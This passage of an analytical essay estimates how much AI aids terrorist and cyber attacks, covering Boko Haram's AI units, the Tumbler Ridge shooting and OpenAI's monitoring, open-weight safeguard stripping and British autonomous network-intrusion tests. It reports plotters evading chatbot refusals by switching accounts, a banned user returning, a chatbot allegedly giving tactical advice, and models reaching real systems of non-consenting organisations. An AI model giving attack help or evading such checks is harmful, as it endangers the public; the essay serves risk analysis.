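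Also in May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three classmates after spending months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and an attack plan. Stabbing someone requires no technical knowledge, so AI can have added little to the attacker's ability, but it might have affected the decision to attack. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism (unrelated to the developer Moonshot AI), says that chatbots can validate a person's grievances and encourage existing beliefs. Such an effect would raise the attempt rate rather than the chance of success. But Klein also says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

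Some recorded uses of AI give no practical help. DW reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had asked ChatGPT for images of burning cities and had also asked it who is legally responsible when a dropped cigarette causes a fire. Neither request would help anyone start a fire, though the images may be evidence of his state of mind.

### Use is not the same as uplift

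A chat log can show that an attacker used AI, but not that the attack would have failed without it. Finding out how much AI contributed requires estimating the counterfactual, or what the same person would have done with a search engine, a manual or a friend's help instead.

Suppose that a certain kind of attacker has a chance p₀ of success without AI and a higher chance p₁ with it. Among successful attackers who used AI, the share who succeeded because of it is

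(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 40% to 50%, two of every ten successful attacks would have failed without it. If the chance without AI is only 5%, nine of the ten would have failed. The chat logs could look the same in both cases. AI can also reduce the chance of success, as it may have for some of the laboratory volunteers who followed bad advice about materials. An attacker who fails for this reason still appears in the databases as an AI-assisted plotter.

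More plots will also involve AI simply because more people use it. If a region has 100 plots a year and the share in which plotters consult chatbots rises from 10% to 50%, the number of plots involving AI rises from 10 to 50, even if the chatbots have no effect on any of them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that many more attacks will probably involve AI, but that AI will not necessarily cause more attacks or make them more successful.

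Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but argues that AI changes how quickly and easily people can get it. He thinks a bomb-making coach is much more dangerous than a manual. AI's help could matter a great deal for difficult plots, because most people who start one probably give up within months, but it matters less for a stabbing. Dass and Hadley could both be right about different kinds of attack.

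Hadley's organisation sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist cases, and judged 32% of the answers usable. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, who published their results in November 2026, also obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots. These are serious failures of the safeguards on hosted models. But a usable answer provides no uplift if the same person could have found it elsewhere, and a plan that looks viable to an investigator may still fail at production or delivery.

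Police records could provide a better comparison. Investigators could record which suspects had used AI while preparing attacks, what they used it for, and how far every suspect's plot got, with or without AI. The comparison wouldn't be as good as a randomized trial, because people who turn to a chatbot may be younger or have fewer contacts than those who don't. It would also need many more cases than ICCT has. If six of twelve AI-assisted plots led to an attack, the true rate could be from about 21% to 79%.

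### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about real users comes from a study of Boko Haram, an armed jihadist movement in Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published the study in July 2026. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. One of them, quoted in ADF Magazine, compared AI to "a human robot" and said the group used it a lot. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* says the former members described AI use mainly in 2023 and 2024, though one could speak about 2025.

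HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes findings that foreign jihadists came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and gave advice afterwards. Both factions created specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the models themselves, so they sent questions to a unit or a commander and received answers.

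The factions used several well-known hosted models before, during and after attacks. They asked about explosives, captured weapons, tactics, security and why earlier operations had gone wrong. The models sometimes refused, but trained members then asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. Former members said AI had made their bombs more powerful and their attacks better coordinated.

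HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The group already had the internet and experienced commanders. Juelich told the news agency AFP that AI added step-by-step instructions and the ability to ask specific questions.

One fighter's story shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from the effect of experience. The group had sent 200 fighters into a battle and lost 60 of them. He said they then learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. But the commanders might have learned the same thing from losing 60 fighters. The claim about bombs has a similar weakness, because bomb-makers also improve with practice.

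In the former members' accounts, specialists ask AI questions and turn the answers into advice for their commanders. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) suggests that AI is automating terrorist groups' planning and decision-making, which goes further than this evidence supports.

The number of ISWAP attacks doesn't show whether AI helped the group either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. AI may have contributed, but the foreign trainers had begun work in 2023, so anyone who attributes the rise to AI alone would have to explain why there were so few attacks in 2024. Changes in the army's deployments, the group's finances or its fight with the rival faction could also affect the number of attacks.

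### What a group can do that a lone actor can't

Boko Haram could act on AI advice in ways few individuals could. Members of ISWAP, a Boko Haram splinter group, used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, a stunt they had seen in a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen fighters died in training and eight succeeded. A former member said the group could jump the trenches in its next attack.

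If those 26 people were everyone who tried, a lone rider with the same advice would have had about a 31% chance of success and a 69% chance of dying while practicing. A group of 26 is almost certain to produce at least one rider who can do it (1 − 0.69²⁶ is more than 99.9%). The model supplied advice, but the group gained the practical skill through practice that killed many of its members. The survivors can then teach others.

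Organisations have other advantages. Boko Haram's members could practise in camps where police were unlikely to interrupt them. Specialists could spend their time on AI while others fought, obtained materials or built weapons, and the group kept what it had learned when a member left. A lone actor has to do all of this work, often at home, where neighbours may notice an explosion. The interviews are therefore good evidence that organised groups will invest in AI, but weak evidence about how much it helps one person.

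Some groups have a reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing that lone actors lack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits and resources, and could lose their support through such attacks. Some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional.

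Boko Haram's system also shows why counting accounts can mislead, since a few trained people can ask questions on behalf of a whole faction. Elsewhere, supporters of extremist groups have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers cited by DW. If a group like this moved from hosted accounts to its own hardware, it would count as one private operator, but perhaps thousands of people would benefit from the answers.

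### A few plots among hundreds of millions of users

ICCT listed twelve plots in about 22 months, or about 6.5 a year. The EU, Britain, the United States and Canada together have about 900 million people. If a third of them (300 million) use AI chatbots, the rate is about 0.02 known plots per million users a year. The rate would be about 0.04 with 150 million users and 0.01 with 600 million.

These rates are very low. If each user had even a one-in-a-million chance per year of using AI in a violent plot, 300 million users would produce 300 such plots a year, about 46 times the known number. A large part of the population now has access to a capable chatbot, and hardly any of those people have become known plotters, as one would expect if intent is rare and access does little to create it.

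The EU rate given earlier was 0.1 attacks per million inhabitants a year, including foiled ones. If AI users plotted at that rate, 300 million of them would account for about 30 attacks a year. The 6.5 known AI-assisted plots a year are about a fifth of that, which suggests that many plotters who use chatbots don't use them for the plot, or that nobody has reported it when they do. It doesn't show that AI makes people less violent. The comparison is rough because ICCT includes extremist plots that Europol might not count as terrorism.

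At the same rate, 10,000 private operators would produce one known AI-assisted plot about every 4,600 years. If people who choose private hardware were a thousand times as likely to plot, the interval would be four to five years. This rate can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the best-documented cases involve users of hosted models.

Official threat assessments have not changed much either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they cover little of the latest models' use. Attack totals would also miss a small effect, because chance alone typically moves the West's count of about 50 a year by about seven. Nobody could detect a 10% increase caused by AI in a single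 year. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects this kind of gradual change, "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### How far the ratio could be wrong

Investigators don't learn of every use of AI, and security agencies often keep what they learn to themselves. An attacker may delete the conversations or run the model privately, and police may have no reason to search a dead attacker's accounts. (What providers can see, including in the Tumbler Ridge case, belongs to the next section.)

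Known plots can contain only so much undetected AI use. At the EU's rate of 0.1 per million, 900 million people would produce about 90 attacks and foiled attacks a year. If all of them had involved AI, the true number would be about 14 times ICCT's count. A larger error would have to come from plots that police never discovered, or from violence that Europol's definition leaves out. The count also omits AI-assisted computer intrusions, which need separate treatment.

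Delay also makes the current number look smaller than it is. Details often emerge only in court, months or years after an arrest, and some people who began plotting with AI help in 2026 have not yet acted. If the number of AI-assisted plots doubled every year and plots took an average of a year to become public, the latest count would be about half the true number. With a two-year delay, it would be about a quarter.

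The ratio also gives every plot the same weight, although a successful plot to start an epidemic could kill more people than all the others combined. It also reflects only what people did with the models they had at the time. Much of the Boko Haram evidence concerns chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers were asking questions by early 2025. A model that could guide a novice through difficult production work might raise the number of successful attacks even if the number of users, and the number who want to hurt people, stayed the same.

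## What changes when no provider can see the use

Nearly all known AI-assisted plots involved hosted models, where a company had some chance to notice and intervene. No company has that chance when an operator runs a model privately, so the extra risk depends partly on how often providers of hosted models actually notice misuse and intervene.

### Where someone can stop misuse

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the checks on ChatGPT. The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with violence. Automated systems scan conversations and flag some for trained staff to review. OpenAI can then close the account, and it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The table compares these checks with what remains on private hardware.

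| Control | Hosted model | Private operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The provider can tighten the rules for every user at once | The model refuses as its developer trained it to, unless someone has removed that training |
| Monitoring | Automated scans and human reviewers | Only if the operator chooses to look |
| Account closure | Possible, though the person may open another account | Possible only where the operator and the user are different, as at a university |
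| Report to police | The provider decides | The operator decides |
| Records for investigators | On the provider's servers | On the operator's machine, if anyone kept them |
| Suppliers, bystanders and ordinary policing | Still in place | Still in place |

A user who keeps asking is more likely to get past a model's refusals, but also more likely to be noticed by the provider. Suppose a model refuses 57% of dangerous questions and each question has a 10% chance of leading to human review. If these chances are independent, the model will refuse all of a user's first five questions only 6% of the time (0.57⁵), but the chance of at least one review is 41%. After 20 questions it is 88%. Real refusals are not independent, since a model that refuses one question will often refuse the next one on the same subject. Still, a long plot gives a provider many chances to notice it, and the provider has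 none of these chances when the user runs the model privately.

Losing the provider's oversight matters less when the other controls are strong. If a provider would stop a fifth of plots and the other controls would stop half of the rest, 40 plots in 100 would succeed with a hosted model and 50 with a private one. If the other controls would stop 98%, the figures would be 1.6 and 2. The number of successful plots rises by a quarter in both cases, but that means 10 extra attacks per 100 plots in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

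### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home. DW reports that she then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. According to Mother Jones (2026), the user had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. Monitoring had alerted people inside the company to a possible danger, but nobody who could have intervened in Tumbler Ridge heard about it.

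The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had a system for finding banned users who return, but that it discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

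In September, Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and reported that the chatbot had given her tactical advice. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. If the conversations are genuine, the model also failed to refuse.

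Teachers, students and a principal who survived the Tumbler Ridge attack allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning it and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's own account is that its reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. British Columbia has also sued the company over the failure to notify the authorities, Moon reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

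The chat records could help settle the question, but few outsiders have seen them. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The RCMP told The Canadian Press that every company had complied with its requests. Both statements can be true, since police can legally demand evidence in a criminal investigation.

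Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police would have had eight months to act, compared with one day for the Finnish police who interviewed Matti Saari, but might have decided that violent writing gave them no grounds to intervene. Under the invented rates used earlier for warnings from friends and relatives, police believe 60% of reports and act in time on 70% of those, so a report would prevent an attack 42% of the time.

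If the attacker had used a private model from the start, OpenAI would have had nothing to flag, and investigators would have had to recover the conversations from her own computer. The result would probably have been the same, because OpenAI had the opportunity to warn someone outside the company and didn't.

The case also suggests that hosted monitoring can work even when unmonitored models are available. After losing her account, the attacker opened another with the same company, although she could have downloaded a free model. This fits the finding that only about a quarter of the lone attackers in one detailed sample took any steps to keep their plots secret. Hosted monitoring may become less effective as private models become easier to install and use.

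### What OpenAI changed

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report an account like the one it had banned. Under its revised criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the work started before the attack. O'Leary doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they were already in force before the attack, reviewing old bans might have identified the account.

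Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that in October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on conversations about weapons and past mass attacks. Teenagers will lose access to practical details about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. A provider can make such a change for every user of a hosted model, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

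OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so the number doesn't show how much its practice has changed. At that pace, it would make about 800 referrals a year. ICCT lists about 6.5 known AI-assisted plots a year in Europe and North America. Even if every plot had led to a referral, they would account for less than 1% of the total. The comparison is crude because OpenAI has users worldwide and also reports other kinds of violence, but it suggests that most referrals concern people who were not about to carry out a terrorist attack. The planned public reports would be much more useful if they included what the police found.

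OpenAI volunteers warnings more often than governments request conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Police usually need a suspect before they can make a request, so a provider's own monitoring is more likely to alert them to an unknown plotter.

Twenty-one American prosecutors asked AI companies in December 2026 to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The prosecutors objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. Their letters also went to DeepSeek, which has released open-weight models. DeepSeek could follow this advice on its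 own service, but it has no way to review conversations when other people run its models on their own hardware.

### Compliance is not uplift

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) gives more detail on the benchmark in which about a third of the answers from 27 models were usable. The models fully refused 57% of requests. Two open models stripped of their safety controls complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

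If every model received the same number of requests, and compliance means about the same as usable help, the other 25 models gave usable answers about 28% of the time. That would make the stripped models more than three times as compliant. Each test consisted of a single question in English, and the first version covers only 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist use the organisation has identified. The organisation calls the results a conservative floor. For hosted models, the test measures only refusals, not whether a provider would have noticed the questions and closed the account.

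Among models with their controls intact, whether a model was open or closed did not determine how well it did. Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked with Anthropic's Claude among the safest. But Falcon3's controls offer little protection against a private operator who wants to do harm, because free tools can remove them.

Hosted safeguards have also failed under more persistent testing. The US Government Accountability Office obtained attack plans from hosted chatbots. According to its paper *Artificial Intelligence*, the plans contained no new information, but the chatbots assembled them within hours rather than weeks or months.

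Stripping a model's controls can increase its compliance far more than it increases a plotter's chance of success. Suppose that a plotter has a 10% chance of success without AI and a 12% chance with answers to every question, and that the benefit is proportional to the share of questions answered. If stripping the controls raised that share from 28% to 94.5%, compliance would more than triple, but the chance of success would rise only from about 10.6% to about 11.9%, an increase of about an eighth.

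Compliance rates can also make the difference look too small. If someone's plot depended on five answers available nowhere else, and each request had an independent 28% chance of success, they would get all five only about 0.2% of the time. With the stripped models, the figure would be 75%. The benchmark can't show which example is closer to reality, because its graders judged text rather than what people managed to do with it.

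Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" and links them to more than 70 deaths. Its list is longer than ICCT's because it covers mass violence as well as terrorism, but it can't show what AI contributed either.

### Testing an open model before release

A developer that can't monitor a model after release has a strong reason to find out beforehand what an attacker could make it do. In a 2025 worst-case study, OpenAI tried to find this out for its open-weight model gpt-oss by giving it extra training, which the company calls "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, it used hacking challenges.

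The retrained gpt-oss still performed worse than the closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas. This helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. The method is much more informative than testing whether the original model refuses, since it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. But the study measured the model's performance on tests, not what people could do with its help. A developer also can't be sure it has found the worst case, because the weights stay in circulation and others may have better training methods a year later.

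The study's reassuring result dates from mid-2025. Anthropic's April 2026 trial found that Claude Mythos Preview helped trained biologists write virus procedures with fewer critical failures. If open-weight models trail it by three to ten months, one with similar ability would be available to private operators between July 2026 and February 2027. AISI's 2026 tests of open models in computer security and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark cover only parts of the question. The low score for gpt-oss in 2025 does not show how a much stronger model would perform in a worst-case test.

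### Which parts of the stage model change

In Righetti's model, running an AI privately does not affect the number of actors (A), because it doesn't change anyone's education or wealth. It could raise laboratory success (L) and operational success (O) if a hosted model would have refused to help, and it could also raise O because no provider can alert the police. The attempt rate (R) could rise if people feel safer when nobody is watching, though no study has measured this. Escalation (E) and deaths (D) depend on what happens after a release, so running an AI privately affects them only if an unrestricted model helps someone choose or carry out a more dangerous attack.

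Righetti's main scenario already assumes an AI without refusals. Its 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic is therefore closer to the risk from an unrestricted private model than from a well-guarded hosted one. If hosted safeguards would prevent a share s of the risk that AI adds, moving everyone to private models would increase the yearly risk by

s × (risk with unrestricted AI − risk without AI)

The table applies this to Righetti's scenario and to the much smaller gain suggested by the 2025 laboratory trial. The shares are invented.

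| Effect of unrestricted AI on yearly risk | Increase if safeguards prevent 30% | Increase if safeguards prevent 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 0.15% to 0.20% (laboratory trial) | 0.015 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| From 0.15% to 1.05% (main scenario) | 0.27 percentage points | 0.72 percentage points |

These increases are for the whole world, and ten thousand ordinary operators would account for only a tiny part of them. The calculation also leaves out any rise in attempts caused by the lack of monitoring.

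Running AI privately adds a lot of misuse risk only if AI gives a great deal of practical help and hosted safeguards stop much of that help. Someone who thinks AI helps little, or that the safeguards hardly work, should expect little added risk.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release can cite Tumbler Ridge and the GAO test as evidence that closed services offer less protection than their owners suggest. They can also point out that without open models, ordinary users would lose benefits such as privacy and independent safety research. Each time a provider lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it exposes more private conversations from people who were never going to hurt anyone.

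The case for provider oversight depends more on whether safeguards can be improved than on how well hosted safeguards work today. OpenAI changed its referral criteria after a disastrous decision, and the change applied to its whole service. Developers can't correct downloaded copies of an open-weight model this way. This argument is strongest for biological attacks, where future models may help much more than current ones and one success could kill millions.

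AI does little to help someone carry out a shooting or stabbing, so when a model runs privately, the loss of a possible warning matters more than the unrestricted answers. OpenAI had such a warning about Tumbler Ridge. If providers learn to pass on the right warnings, running models privately will remove a more valuable safeguard than it does now.

Nobody can withdraw open models that have already been released, so the remaining decisions are about whether to release new ones. Blocking a model that adds no dangerous capability to those already available would deprive users of a great deal and prevent little harm. A block could be worthwhile for the first open model able to guide a novice through difficult production work.

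Tech Against Terrorism favours action where people evaluate and distribute models, rather than a ban. It asks governments to treat the circulation of versions stripped of their safeguards as a major national security concern. Websites that share models could remove those versions, which might put off people who aren't determined enough to look elsewhere. This would leave ordinary open models available to hospitals and researchers but would not affect stripped copies already on private machines.

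## Cyber attacks, where every step is digital

A model on private hardware can help plan a biological attack, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Every stage of a cyber attack, by contrast, happens on a computer, so an AI agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions) can do the work itself. The attacker doesn't need the practical skill that most novices in the laboratory trial lacked.

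Cyber attacks are also cheap to attempt. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long run against a simulated company network cost AISI about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed models, about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. By contrast, a serious attempt to start an epidemic takes at least a month of work in Righetti's model.

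Suppose each attempt on a new target has a 0.5% chance of success. At $85 per attempt, $1,000 buys 11 attempts, which give a 5% chance of at least one success. At $1.19 per attempt, it buys 840, which give a 99% chance. The cheaper model is probably worse, but even with a tenth of the success rate, it would give a 34% chance of at least one success.

Cyber attacks also differ from biological ones in motive, because many people want money and hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Estimates of the yearly damage from cyber crime run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

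### When more access means more attacks

These conditions make cyber crime the best fit for a proportional model. Suppose ten of the 10,000 private operators are criminals, each attacks 1,000 targets a year, and 1% of attacks succeed. They would break into 100 networks a year. If the number of operators doubled and the share of criminals stayed the same, they would break into 200. By comparison, if the original 10,000 operators were all science graduates, they would attempt to cause an epidemic about once every 3,300 years at the rate in Righetti's model.

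Even for cyber attacks, counting operators can give a misleading estimate of risk. An operator who rents ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many agents, so attacks could multiply even if the number of operators stays the same.

Attackers also compete for the same victims. If they choose vulnerable companies at random, and each company faces an average of *a* attacks a year that are good enough to succeed, the share that suffers at least one break-in is

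1 − e^(−a)

When *a* is 0.01, about 1% of these companies suffer a break-in, and doubling the attacks raises the share to 2%. When *a* is 1, the share is 63%, and doubling the attacks raises it only to 86%. The number of victims therefore grows in proportion to attacks only while most of these companies escape attack.

### SaferAI's nine models

The research organisation SaferAI published nine models of cyber attacks in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Like other stage models, each model multiplies estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars from each success.

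Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. The risk from phishing by amateurs rose the most, because AI was already good at gathering information about people and writing personal messages to them. Risk fell for espionage by top state agencies and for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average.

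None of the four factors accounted for most of the change across the models. SaferAI measured each factor's contribution on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. The following example uses invented figures.

| Factor | Change with AI | Share of the total increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | × 1.5 | 27% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1.2 | 12% |
| Chance of success | × 2 | 46% |
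| Damage per success | × 1.25 | 15% |

Together these changes multiply the risk by 4.5, although no single factor more than doubles. A study that measured only the chance of success would miss more than half of the increase.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor in SaferAI's results. The estimates assumed that more attempts would raise the risk of detection by the police, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to make them. These assumptions may be the most dated part of the work, because agents that run unattended have improved greatly since then.

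AI gave the most uplift at three stages: getting into a network, running hostile software there, and causing the final damage. The detailed results also include gaining wider permissions and moving to other machines. The pattern varied between models, and in some, AI lowered the chance of getting in.

The main weakness is that most of the estimates came from language models. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI asked language models to play the part of experts, and one human reviewed their answers. When the language models also estimated the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times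 as large. Most of the estimates behind the "seven of nine" result may therefore be too low. One human expert also seems to have made a mistake, giving a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently after overlooking the latter. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### A worm that needs one hard part

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They think worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine.

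The bottleneck for such a worm is what the study calls an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without any action by the user and can spread by itself. Halstead and Righetti, and most of the people they surveyed, consider it much harder to develop than the other parts of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

The events of 2017 support this view. In April, a group published advanced exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms appeared within two months. Like Nobel's dynamite, the leak gave people a finished product. It shows what can happen when attackers no longer have to do the hardest part themselves, although states rather than lone actors have carried out the recent major attacks.

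AI can work directly on the hardest step of a cyber attack, so the calculation is very different from the one for a biological virus. Suppose a worm requires three ordinary tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and an elite exploit with a 1% chance. The overall chance of success is about 0.5%. If AI raises the exploit's chance to 25%, the overall chance rises to about 13%, even if the other tasks get no easier.

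Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters to imagine that AI had reached a similar level. In their scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. They also assumed by default that the models had open weights and no safeguards. In their risk model, the extra expected damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm.

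Survey respondents also estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. The median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one $10 billion attack roughly tripled. These totals include the damage expected without better AI. If a two- to fivefold rise brought the total to $20 billion, AI would account for $10 billion to $16 billion of it.

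Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The evidence that intent would not be the main obstacle is better. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of machines, until better security made this much harder. There is no comparable record of individuals starting epidemics.

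### How much has changed since the estimates

Both studies gathered their estimates before the largest recent advances. SaferAI's figures for current AI date from October 2025, and GovAI's survey ended in January 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and newer models have improved faster than that.

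In the worm survey, the median forecaster expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are far better than their predecessors at developing exploits. They don't think the threshold has been met, because nobody had released such a model without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

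A later test suggests that AI has made progress on the hard part but hasn't mastered it. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, which Irregular calls "elite", though it may not use the word in the same sense as GovAI.

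### The British network tests

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the strongest result so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took AISI five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak route for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

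| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No human helped the models during a run. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. No model had finished AISI's much easier network, which imitates a small company with weak defences, until April. Twelve successes in 12 runs leave little doubt that the model usually succeeds, but it may not always do so, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

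Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The network had automated security controls, but no staff to watch for intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, but without any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

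The lack of defenders in these tests matters most. Suppose an intrusion takes 200 actions, and each has a 1% chance of alerting someone who stops it. Even an attacker whose every action worked would finish only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). In AISI's earlier tests, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they had no incentive to avoid detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests need active defenders, and suggests that the standard hacking puzzles may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models.

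The main reason to doubt that test scores predict real attacks is that a score measures technical skill, while a crime's success also depends on the victim's response and on whether the attack pays. SaferAI's models have this problem too, because they convert scores on two sets of hacking tasks into numbers of attackers and dollars of damage.

But a test network can also be harder to break into than a real one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems belonging to organisations that had not agreed to take part, mostly using basic methods. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can look for the weakest, so the average quality of defences may matter less than the number of companies with very poor ones.

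Private operators can't download either Astra model. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, private operators could first run an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra on their own hardware between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in 2026. Private operators can remove safeguards, so AISI's test describes their situation better than that of ordinary users of hosted models.

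### Intrusions outside the laboratory

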